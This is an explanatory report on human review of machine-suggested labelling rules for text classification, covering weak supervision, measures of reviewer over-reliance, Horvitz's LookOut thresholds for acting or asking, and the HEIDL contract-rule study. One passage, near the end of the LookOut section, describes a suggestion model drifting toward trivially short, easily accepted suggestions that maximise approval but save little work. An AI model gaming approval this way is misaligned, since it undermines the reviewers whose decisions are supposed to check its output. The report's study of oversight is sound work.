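# Human control over machine-suggested rules and labels in text classification

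## How suggested labelling rules work and what the reviewer decides

Text classification means sorting texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam for emails, positive and negative for product reviews, or subjects for contract clauses. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled, often thousands of them. Labelling is slow, and it is also expensive when it requires a lawyer or a doctor. A labelling rule, also called a "labelling function" in the research literature, speeds this up by assigning a label to any text that meets a stated condition and abstaining otherwise. But Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020) observe in *Interactive Weak Supervision* that people struggle to think of effective rules after the first few.

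Since the late 1990s, researchers have built systems in which a program proposes some of the rules, labels or criteria, and a person accepts, edits or rejects each one. This report calls each proposal a suggestion and the person the reviewer. How much the reviewer protects against bad suggestions can be measured, and the quantities involved are simple enough to work out by hand.

### One rule, 1,000 comments

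A common teaching example is the rule "if the comment contains 'http', label it spam". Rubrix's *Weak supervision*, a guide to a labelling tool, includes it among nine rules for YouTube comments. Suppose that half of 1,000 comments under music videos are spam, and that 120 of the 1,000 contain 'http'. Of those 120, 108 are spam.

The rule's coverage, the share of all texts to which it applies, is then 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. Its precision, the share of its positive decisions that are right, is 108 out of 120, or 90%. Its recall, the share of the texts it should find that it does find, is 108 out of 500 spam comments, or 22%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 35%. F1 is low because a single rule is not expected to catch all spam. The rule abstains on the other 880 comments, leaving them to other rules.

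Accepting the rule takes one decision and labels 120 comments. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024) use this advantage in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, where an answer about a rule labels every text the rule covers, while an answer about a single text labels only that text. Mistakes multiply too. Accepting the link rule adds 12 wrong labels to the sample, and would add 12,000 to a million comments of the same kind, whereas mislabelling a single comment adds only one. If the rule were right only 40% of the time, accepting it would add 72 wrong labels to the sample and 72,000 to the million.

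All 12 wrong labels are on honest comments that contain a link, such as a link to the lyrics or a live version. A classifier trained on them may well learn that such comments are spam, which makes these errors worse than scattered ones. Rejecting the rule by mistake usually does less harm. It loses 108 correct labels, but other rules may supply some of them.

### From rules to a classifier

Weak supervision means training a classifier on labels produced by imperfect rules instead of by hand. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented the first end-to-end system for doing this with rules that overlap and contradict each other. The system first runs every rule on every unlabelled text, producing a table with a row for each text and a column for each rule. Each cell holds either a vote for a label or an abstention. In many rows every rule abstains, and in others the votes conflict.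 For example, if a three-word YouTube comment contains a link, Rubrix's link rule votes spam, but another of its rules votes harmless because the comment has fewer than five words.

Next, a statistical model settles such conflicts without access to the right answers. It estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree with one another. For example, suppose three rules vote on every comment, make independent mistakes, and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The 90% and 80% rules are both right on 72% of comments and both wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%. The 90% and 70% rules agree on 66%, and the 80% and 70% rules on 62%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces those three agreement rates, so the rates are enough to calculate the accuracies. Snorkel also relies on agreement between rules, but it searches for the weights that make the whole table of votes most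 probable instead of solving three equations.

The model then weighs the votes. Suppose the link rule is right 90% of the time and the short-comment rule 70%. If their errors are independent and half of all comments are spam, the odds that the disputed comment is spam are 9/1 × 3/7, or 27 to 7, and the model gives it the label "spam" with a probability of 79%. Ratner and colleagues found that weighing improved label accuracy over a plain majority vote by 7 points on a radiology task, but by only 0.1 points on a task they call Chem. Weighing helps little when few texts get more than one vote, because there is little to weigh, or when every text gets many votes, because the majority is then usually right.

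Last, the user trains an ordinary classifier on these probabilistic labels. The classifier can learn patterns that no rule covers. In a task on harmful effects of chemicals, all 33 of the team's rules abstained on a sentence that linked magnesium to the disease myasthenia gravis, but the trained network still classified it correctly.

A model that combines the votes of labelling rules can misjudge their accuracy if it assumes that the rules err independently. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten rules. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that treats all ten as independent estimates that the identical rules are right 100% of the time and the good ones 50%. Snorkel therefore looks for correlated pairs of rules and corrects for them. The problem still matters to a reviewer because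 a program that suggests rules can easily produce five wordings of one idea. All five look equally reasonable, and if the idea is bad, a reviewer who accepts them all gives it five votes.

Language models can now label text directly, but Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) point out that explicit rules still take little computation to run, give repeatable results, and are easy to inspect and version. In *RuleChef*, a language model writes these rules. On passages from court decisions, the rules took 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with about 1,500 milliseconds for prompting a language model.

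### Where a person comes in

People can take part at almost any stage of this process. Some propose rules themselves or mark the evidence from which a program builds them, while others only approve or reject suggestions. A reviewer may also edit a suggested rule, for instance by exempting links to the video site itself. People can test a rule on held-out data, which consists of labelled texts that nobody consulted while writing the rules. They can also withdraw a rule that performs badly, but this only helps if somebody also removes the labels it produced and retrains the classifier.

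Tools differ in what they show the reviewer. Rubrix prints a table with each rule's coverage, its overlaps and conflicts with other rules, and its precision on labelled texts. *Data Programming by Demonstration* (Evensen and colleagues, 2020) describes RULER, a system in which the user can also open a rule and see texts it mislabelled. No suggested rule enters RULER's model until the user selects it.

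Not every system requires a person to approve each rule. The program that Boecking and colleagues built generates a candidate rule for each word and label and shows the candidates one at a time to a reviewer, who says whether each is useful. From the answers, it also predicts the accuracy of rules it has not shown. One version adds every rule with a predicted accuracy above 70% to the final set, including rules that no person has seen. Another version, meant for settings with security or legal constraints, gives the reviewer the same task but includes only the rules the reviewer has accepted.

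Boecking and colleagues tested the stricter version with nine people with a computer science background, who judged rules for classifying film and product reviews as positive or negative. They made few mistakes and needed a median of 3 to 4 seconds per rule, compared with 8 to 19 seconds for labelling a text. After about 100 answers, the resulting classifiers did roughly as well as those built with a simulated expert, a program that answers from the known correct labels. The result is encouraging, but the researchers deliberately chose easy tasks that most English speakers could judge without training, such as recognising that "terrible" signals a bad review.

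Harder material shows the difference between formal control, the power to reject a suggestion, and effective control, the ability to notice which suggestions deserve rejection. This distinction draws on work about human oversight of AI in general. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions. A reject button supplies only the causal power, and sometimes not even that. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise argue that intervention depends on both understanding and the means to act, and warn that poor design leaves people responsible for harm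 they have no real ability to prevent.

What a reviewer can notice depends largely on what the screen shows. Boecking and colleagues showed reviewers the word and the intended label, along with four random texts to which the rule applied, which they were told to consult only if necessary. If a rule matches 120 comments and is right on only 72 of them (60% precision), a reviewer who reads four random matches has about a one in eight chance of finding all four correctly labelled. A reviewer who skips them has only the wording to go on. Showing more information does not always help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects evidence that people who can override an algorithm often make worse decisions when they do, and that explanations can increase their trust in incorrect recommendations.

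### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reviewers can rely on suggestions too much or too little. Over-reliance is measured as the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right suggestions that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a program suggests 100 rules, 80 good and 20 bad, and the reviewer accepts 76 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones. The approval rate is 90%. Over-reliance, the share of bad rules accepted, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance, the share of good rules rejected, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Of the 90 accepted rules, 76 are good, so the review has raised the share of good rules from 80% to 84%.

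The approval rate gives no hint of this. Write g for the share of good suggestions, u for under-reliance and o for over-reliance. Then

approval rate = g × (1 − u) + (1 − g) × o

and in the example 0.90 = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70. Even someone who knew g would have one equation with two unknowns. Very different reviewers fit the same 90%:

| Reviewer who accepts 90 of 100 | Good accepted (of 80) | Bad accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Good share of accepted rules |
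|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 80 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 89% |
| The example | 76 | 14 | 70% | 5% | 84% |
| Random choice, on average | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Worst possible | 70 | 20 | 100% | 12.5% | 78% |

Review improves the set only if the reviewer accepts good rules at a higher rate than bad ones. In the example, those rates are 95% and 70%, so the odds that a rule is good rise by a factor of 95/70, from 4:1 to about 5.4:1. Approving 90 rules at random would not improve the set on average, but the log would show the same number of approvals.

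Published over-reliance figures need careful comparison because researchers use different denominators. The 14 bad rules accepted in the example are 70% of the bad suggestions, 16% of the accepted ones and 14% of all suggestions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed metric. One over-reliance formula they list counts the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones on the machine's advice, and divides by all decisions on which person and machine at first disagreed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) is closer to the definition here, as it measures how often users switched when the AI was wrong and they had first answered differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance of 1.7%, but this is a share of the occasions on which people were right to begin with,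 so it is not comparable with the 70%.

Some reviewers who accept a wrong label from the machine would have made the same mistake without it. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people got 52% to 54% of the relevant texts wrong when they saw no machine label, and 66% to 76% wrong when they saw an incorrect one.

All these measures require knowing which suggestions were wrong, and in ordinary use nobody does. Organisations do, however, have a log of reviewers' decisions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The paper's title implies that reviewers became less attentive, which may well be right, but better code would also increase approvals and reduce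 requests for changes.

A more direct check is to plant suggestions that are known to be wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for AI agents that need human approval, with a block that stops the planted proposals from taking effect. It argues that where approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the written policy states. For labelling rules, one could mix 20 bad rules into the suggestions, keep them out of the training data, and count how many the reviewer accepts. Twenty is a small sample, so if the reviewer accepts 14, the estimated acceptance rate for bad rules is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

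## LookOut: when a program should act, ask or wait

A program can suggest an action for a reviewer to accept or reject, act without asking, or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set out a way of choosing between these options. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can start the next step. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program that offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. A tool that suggests labelling rules has to choose between the same three options.

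### Agents or direct manipulation

Interface researchers of the 1990s disagreed about how much software should do without being asked. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can reverse it. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built software agents, programs that learn users' habits and act for them. Shneiderman and Maes debated at two conferences in 1997, and excerpts appeared as their *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

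Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He argued that people who understand a display and can predict how it will behave are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it. In one of his examples, some unexpected lines on a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases turned out to be drug arrests from one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people can see in a tenth of a second.

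Maes answered that computers were becoming more complex while their users were becoming less expert, and that overloaded people have to delegate. Even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing its engine, Maes would still want somebody else to repair it. But Maes also called the two approaches complementary and insisted that users must understand an agent and never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", agreeing that adaptive algorithms may help as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

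Horvitz cites this debate and builds on its points of agreement. LookOut ran on top of an ordinary calendar that people could still operate by hand. Horvitz added a calculation of when help is worth the risk of being unwelcome.

### What LookOut did with an email

When the user opened a message, LookOut first classified its text. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature of a text a weight and adds up the weights. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. For each new message, it produced a probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule something. The label was unusual for text classification because it described the reader's intention rather than the message's subject.

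If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. If the probability was moderate, it asked whether the user wanted help. If the probability was high, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit and save. It interpreted dates relative to when the message was sent, so "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday meant today. If LookOut could not determine a time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month.

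LookOut could ask its question in a plain dialog box or through an animated character that spoke aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Shneiderman had argued in 1997 that human-like characters deceive users and undermine their sense of responsibility. LookOut also timed its offers. Horvitz's team had measured how long people spent on a message before turning to the calendar, and found that the delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off.

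Horvitz gives no accuracy figure for the classifier and no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so the paper shows how such a system can work but not how much it helped.

### The threshold for acting

A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the user. Horvitz starts from four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, and the user either has the goal in question or does not. Write A for acting, G for the user having the goal, ¬ for "not", and p for the probability of G given the text of the message. The expected utilities are then

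EU(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(wait) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

To find where acting becomes the better choice, subtract the second line from the first. Let b be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and let h be the harm of acting when the user does not, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). The difference is p × b − (1 − p) × h, which is zero at the threshold

p* = h ÷ (h + b)

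The program should act above the threshold p* and wait below it. The threshold is 50% if the harm is as large as the benefit, and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit.

Asking adds a third option with its own two utilities, u(D,G) and u(D,¬G), where D stands for dialogue. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is also worth less than a wanted action that comes without one. This typically produces two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and another between asking and acting. The following utilities are invented for illustration:

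| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2p, and waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.5p. Waiting and asking are equally good at p of about 0.29, and asking and acting are equally good at p = 0.75, so the program waits below the first value, asks between the two, and acts above the second. At p = 0.5, for example, asking is worth 0.70, waiting 0.55, and acting 0.50.

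An unwanted appointment costs the user a few seconds. An unwanted labelling rule may mislabel thousands of texts, so suppose that the utility of an unwanted action is −1 instead of 0. Acting is now worth 2p − 1, and it overtakes asking only at p = 0.89. The threshold between waiting and asking stays at 0.29, because neither option involves acting. A program that is 80% sure would thus create the appointment unasked but would put the rule to a reviewer. (Horvitz's scale runs from 0 to 1, but adding 1 to every utility and halving the result brings these numbers onto it without moving any threshold.)

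The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted action is then worse, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without wanted help is then worse. If interruptions are annoying enough to lower both utilities of asking by 0.2 in the original example, the program should never ask and should act whenever p is above 0.53.

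LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is easier than assigning numbers to outcomes, but it still implies a judgement about their relative value. The 70% cut-off for adding unseen rules in Boecking and colleagues' system is a similar threshold, and whether it is sensible depends on how much harm a bad rule does.

### The twelve principles

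The calculation covers only part of Horvitz's advice. The paper lists twelve principles, which fall into four groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Principles |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether and when to step in | Automate where it adds real value; allow for uncertainty about the user's goals; consider the user's attention when timing a service; weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties; ask in order to resolve key uncertainties |
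| Limiting the damage of a wrong guess | Make the service easy to start and stop; keep the cost of poor guesses low; do less when unsure |
| Working together | Let the user refine results; behave in socially appropriate ways; remember recent interactions |
| Improving | Keep learning by observing the user |

Rule suggestions should be easy to dismiss because reviewers see so many of them. LookOut treated "nah", a closed message or silence as a refusal. In a rule tool that follows this example, an ignored suggestion does not change the labels.

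A wrong guess by LookOut did little harm, since it usually left the user near the right page of the calendar. Limiting the harm from a wrong rule takes more work. A tool can show which texts a rule would label before the rule takes effect, and can offer a single command that undoes all the rule's effects. In Horvitz's terms, these features raise the utility of an unwanted action, so they lower the threshold for acting.

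When LookOut could not identify the hour, it did less and showed the whole week. Similarly, if a program has low confidence in the rule "contains 'http'" for spam comments, it could propose "contains 'http' and 'subscribe'", which covers fewer comments but may be right more often.

Refinement lets a reviewer keep the useful part of a flawed suggestion. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) examined tools for exploring data through charts and found that they follow only a narrow subset of Horvitz's principles, most commonly refinement.

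Learning from use is harder to get right. LookOut stored a message as calendar-relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading it. A rule tool can similarly learn from what reviewers accept and reject, but a careless acceptance teaches it to suggest more rules of the same kind. Even careful acceptances can mislead it. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained a model on programmers' responses to suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a tool that proposes code. They then had the model choose how much of a correct solution to suggest for each of 164 programming problems. When the programmer's file already held at least the first line of the solution, the model scored a fragment from the first fifth of the text highest in over 60 problems, and the first token, such as the word "return", highest in at least 40. Programmers rarely have reason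 to reject a fragment that short, but it saves them almost no work. A rule tool that learns to maximise approval could likewise drift towards suggesting narrow, obvious rules.

### Asking questions to build a classifier

*BYOC*, short for "Build Your Own Classifier" (Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023), applies the dialogue principle to text classification by having a language model ask the user what the categories mean. The user states a purpose, such as separating important emails from unimportant ones, and may add a first description of each category. The system then shows an email and asks questions about it. In the paper's main example, a doctor's message contains both an advertisement for turmeric and an invitation to book an appointment. The model asks whether health emails are important, and the user replies that they are, and later that all appointments are too. The model then predicts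 a label and explains it, the user corrects the label and explanation if necessary, and the model rewrites the category descriptions. The user can edit the final descriptions.

Thirty people built classifiers for their own email. Each answered three questions about each of ten emails and labelled another ten for the test. The results show where the gain came from:

| What the classifying model received | Accuracy on test emails |
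|---|---|
| Descriptions written by the user alone | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
| Labelled examples and the user's explanations as well | 74.7% |
| The questions and answers as well | 76.7% |
| BYOC's rewritten descriptions instead | 90.0% |

Only 36% of the emails were important, so a classifier that labeled every email unimportant would have scored about 64%, nearly as high as the score with the users' own descriptions. Adding the raw questions and answers raised the score by only two points. Most of the improvement came when the model turned the answers into general descriptions, which users could read and correct. Participants also reported that the questions reminded them of cases they had forgotten.

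Like LookOut, BYOC asks users questions, but it doesn't calculate whether a question is worth asking. Everyone got three questions per email, whether or not the answers were likely to change anything. Bohra and colleagues warn that users may overestimate the quality of their classifiers, especially if they check them on a small sample. Ten emails are too few, since a classifier that is right 70% of the time will get at least nine of them right in about 15% of tests.

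### What the calculation leaves out

Horvitz's thresholds only work if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Suppose a program gives each rule in a group a 92% probability of being good, but only 70% of them are. With the harsher utilities above, the program acts because 92% is over the 89% threshold. But at the true probability of 70%, acting is worth only 0.40, while waiting is worth 0.45 and asking is worth 0.74.

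*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the models' raw confidence as often poorly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models quite consistently accept a task only when their own estimate of success is above some threshold, but that threshold may be in the wrong place. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses a set number of points. With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is above 90%. As the penalties rose, the models' scores on difficult question sets fell well below zero, although they could have scored zero by never answering. A developer can avoid part of this problem by computing the threshold in ordinary code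 and asking the model only for the probability.

No single threshold suits every system. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that ask the user for clarification when their uncertainty passes a threshold. On a shopping task, the average F1 for asking at the right moments was 0.46 at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, but 0.29 at 0.75, and the best threshold varied between models.

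The calculation also depends on the user noticing a bad result. That was reasonable in LookOut, because a wrong appointment appeared on the screen and concerned one message that the user had just read. But a bad classification rule can look sensible while its errors are scattered among thousands of texts. Showing more of the machine's work only partly solves this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer and records its steps. People still had difficulty verifying its work, partly because the agent had made its own assumptions and partly because their ideas of a correct result were subjective and changed.

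The most serious omission, for a system that relies on approval, is the user who says yes without checking. In the example, asking about an unwanted action is worth 0.6 because the user is sure to refuse. Suppose instead that the user approves a share o of unwanted actions, which is over-reliance as defined earlier. If each of those approvals leads to the outcome worth −1, the value of asking about an unwanted action falls to 0.6 − 1.6 × o, and the thresholds move:

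| Over-reliance | Wait below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.29 and 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.72 | never | 0.72 |

If users approve 70% of bad suggestions, asking is never the best option, because the question still takes their time and stops too few bad actions to justify it. By this calculation, the program should act without asking even at a 0.75 probability that the user wants the action, where it should ask if the reviewer is attentive. This doesn't justify removing the reviewer, but a designer who counts a question as a safeguard needs to estimate how often people approve bad suggestions.

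Later work has added some of the missing costs. Mozannar and colleagues, a team that included Horvitz, extended the threshold to code suggestions and put the time spent on checking into the formula. A suggestion is worth showing only if the probability that the programmer accepts it exceeds

(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (time to write the code after a rejection − time to edit it after an acceptance)

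If checking takes 6 seconds, waiting takes none, writing takes 40 and editing takes 10, the threshold is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. The team's predictions of checking time were hardly better than always guessing the median, so they used only the predicted probability of acceptance. On past data from 535 programmers, their method could have hidden about 25% of the suggestions shown, and programmers had rejected about 95% of the ones it could have hidden. But the formula still treats acceptance as a sign of value, even when a programmer accepts bad code in half a second.

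Checking can also take a reviewer more time than it saves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. In the experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a document takes nine lookups of 3 minutes each, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking everything therefore saves time only if the error rate is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. The reviewers in this experiment were AI models. They checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the pattern the theory predicted. People may respond differently, but the calculation illustrates why careful review of each suggestion becomes harder to justify as a program's suggestions improve.

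### Later guidelines

Twenty years after LookOut, a Microsoft team that again included Horvitz condensed 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. The study supports the guidelines' relevance and clarity, but it did not test whether people make better decisions with products that follow them.

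Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles of Horvitz's, including easy dismissal, easy correction and doing less when in doubt. Amershi and colleagues deliberately left out his principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties, because it concerns the underlying model and an evaluator cannot readily see it in an interface. A product with badly chosen thresholds can therefore satisfy all 18. Under the guidelines, a system should also tell users how often it makes mistakes, why it did what it did, and what their action will change, all of which the reviewer of a rule needs to know. For a suggested rule, that could mean showing its precision on labelled texts, the examples that prompted it, and the number of texts it will label if accepted. Explanations of the system's behaviour were among the things the practitioners most often found lacking.

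Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* still presents the same 18 guidelines. In *UX design for agents*, the company adds separate principles for agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision, because it holds that traditional principles do not fully cover them. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently derives 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019. Under these principles, agents should still be restrained about interrupting, as Horvitz proposed, and control should shift between user and agent with the phase and risk of the task.

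One of their principles is that consistent behaviour matters more than accuracy, because people can learn to compensate for predictable errors but not for random ones. This is good advice when a reviewer sees the errors, but not when training a classifier, because consistent errors do more harm there than scattered ones.

Another principle is that designers should prevent unhealthy dependency, which neither Horvitz's twelve principles nor the 18 guidelines address directly. When three evaluators rated nine current agents, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, the agents scored lowest on this principle, averaging −1.22 on a scale from −2 to +2. Zhu and colleagues include emotional dependence on chatbots under this principle, so the score is not a measure of over-reliance, but they propose counting cases of inappropriate reliance as one way to test for it.

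## HEIDL: experts choose among rules learned from legal contracts

HEIDL, a prototype from IBM Research and the University of Michigan, learned 188 labelling rules from legal contracts. An expert then decided which to keep, change or discard. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) call the rules "linguistic expressions" because they refer to the grammar of a sentence as well as its words.

A few months earlier, the same researchers had described RulesLearner, a companion system with the same screen and functions, in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019). For that paper, they interviewed six researchers and developers who write rules for finding information in text. A team often needs several weeks to write a set of rules, and the interviewees considered recall by far the hardest part. Wrong matches are fairly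 easy to find and fix, but it is hard to search for a phrasing that nobody has thought of. A program that has processed thousands of labelled sentences might suggest such phrasings.

### From a sentence to a rule

*Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification* (Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues, 2020) explains how the program learned its rules. A parser first finds the actions in each sentence, along with who performs them, what they affect, and features such as tense. In "Notices may be transmitted electronically, by registered mail", it finds two actions, transmitting and registering, and records "notices" as the object of transmitting.

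The program then applies predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an action. Some look up a word in a dictionary that people compiled by hand, and others check the grammar. The contract task had 183 predicates. A rule combines a few of them, and all of them must hold for the same action. Here are three rules for the label Communication, which covers exchanges of information between the parties to a contract:

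| First predicate | Second predicate | Text that matches |
|---|---|---|
| The verb is "inform" or "transmit" | The object is "notice" | "Notices may be transmitted electronically" |
| The verb is on a list with "notify" and "inform" | A modifier is on a list with "immediately" and "electronically" | "Notify buyer immediately upon completion" |
| The agent, normally the doer of the action, includes "notice" or "communication" | The tense is future | "Notices … will be made to the appropriate contact(s)" |

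There are about 45 million ways to choose four predicates out of 183, so the network learns weights instead of testing every combination. Each rule has up to four slots, and each slot divides a weight of 1 among all the predicates. A slot's score for an action is the total weight of the predicates that hold for that action. The network multiplies the scores of a rule's slots, so a rule scores high only if every slot does. The sentence's score is the highest score that any rule gives to any action in the sentence.

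Suppose a rule with two slots has 0.8 of its first slot's weight on "the verb is 'inform' or 'transmit'" and 0.9 of its second slot's weight on "the object is 'notice'", and no other predicate holds. Transmitting scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and registering scores 0, so the sentence scores 0.72. If the correct label is Communication, training shifts more weight onto those two predicates. After training, the program lists every combination of predicates that still has weight and matches at least one training sentence. It listed 188 rules for Communication.

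### What the expert could do

HEIDL listed the rules with their precision, recall and F1 on the training sentences. The expert could rank them, set a minimum for each measure, or show only rules that contained a certain predicate. In a scenario that Yang and colleagues describe, an engineer cuts the list from 188 rules to 11 in this way. If a predicate made no sense for the label, the expert could remove every rule that contained it in one step.

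For each rule, the expert could read up to four sentences that it labelled correctly and up to four that it labelled incorrectly, with the relevant words highlighted. Errors are harder to miss in this display than in the four random matches that Boecking and colleagues showed their reviewers. However, a rule that is right 95% of the time may appear with four correct and four incorrect examples, so the expert also has to look at the precision figure.

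In a "playground", the expert could drop predicates from a rule to make it match more sentences or add them to make it match fewer, and HEIDL showed examples of the sentences affected. The final classifier consisted only of the rules the expert had approved, without weights, and assigned the label if any of them matched.

Rules overlap, so a rule that looks good by itself can make the set worse. Suppose that 100 sentences concern communication, and that the approved rules match 60 sentences, 54 of them correctly. A new rule matches 20 sentences, 15 of them correctly. If the approved rules already match 14 of those 15 but none of the other five, the new rule adds one correct label and five errors, and F1 falls from 67.5% to 66.3%. HEIDL could show this change before the expert approved the rule.

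### Four people and half an hour

The HEIDL and RulesLearner papers almost certainly report the same study. Both used 28,174 training sentences from 149 IBM procurement contracts and 1,259 test sentences from 11 procurement contracts of other companies. In each paper, four people reviewed suggested rules, and the number of rules and the scores match across the two. The RulesLearner paper adds two people who used the same interface without suggested rules. Sen and colleagues also report on four people and refer to the HEIDL paper for details. The three papers therefore appear to report results from the same six people, only four of whom reviewed suggested rules.

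All six specialised in writing rules for text. They had up to an hour to build a classifier for Communication, without access to the test contracts. Those who were given suggested rules took about 30 minutes and kept five to eight rules each. The researchers compared the results with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sentence word by word and doesn't produce readable rules.

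| Classifier | F1 on the test contracts |
|---|---|
| All 188 machine-learned rules, with their weights | 0.67 |
| Engineer with over 10 years' experience, without suggestions | 0.56 |
| Best of the four experts with suggestions | 0.55 |
| Three experts' rules pooled, average of all combinations | 0.52 |
| LSTM | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Top machine-learned rules, selected automatically | 0.41 |
| One expert with suggestions, average | 0.32 |
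| Less experienced engineer, without suggestions | 0.20 |

(The RulesLearner paper gives the last score as 0.22, but that engineer's recall was 0.11, which limits F1 to about 0.20 even with perfect precision.)

Yang and colleagues state in the RulesLearner paper that people using the system outperformed the LSTM on F1 "by a range of 35.58% to 43.72%". This is almost certainly a reporting error, because the same digits appear in the LSTM's own F1, which ranged from 0.3558 to 0.4372 depending on the size of the network. The pooled rules of three experts averaged 0.52, which is 8 to 16 points above the LSTM, a relative gain of 18% to 45%. The 25% gain in the HEIDL paper is also relative, from 0.44 for the LSTM to 0.55 for the pooled rules of all four experts.

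The members of these three-person teams never worked together. The researchers merged their rules afterwards, and the results depended heavily on one expert. That expert scored 0.55 alone, and adding the rules of any two others left the score at 0.55. The other three experts scored 0.39, about 0.22 and 0.11 alone, and 0.42 with their rules merged.

### Was the combination better than either alone?

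The study does not show that people and machines together do better than either alone, though the RulesLearner paper suggests that they potentially can. The 188 weighted rules scored 0.67 without any review, higher than every set that people selected, and the most experienced engineer scored 0.56 without suggestions. Yang and colleagues treat the weighted rules as a starting point because the weights make the model harder to understand. The experts' task was to produce a small set of readable rules. The best expert's set scored 0.55, well above the 0.41 for automatic selection, but the average expert did worse than automatic selection.

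In this study, using readable rules lowered F1 by at least 12 points. An organisation that has to justify its decisions may accept that loss, and it can also check a short list of rules before using the classifier.

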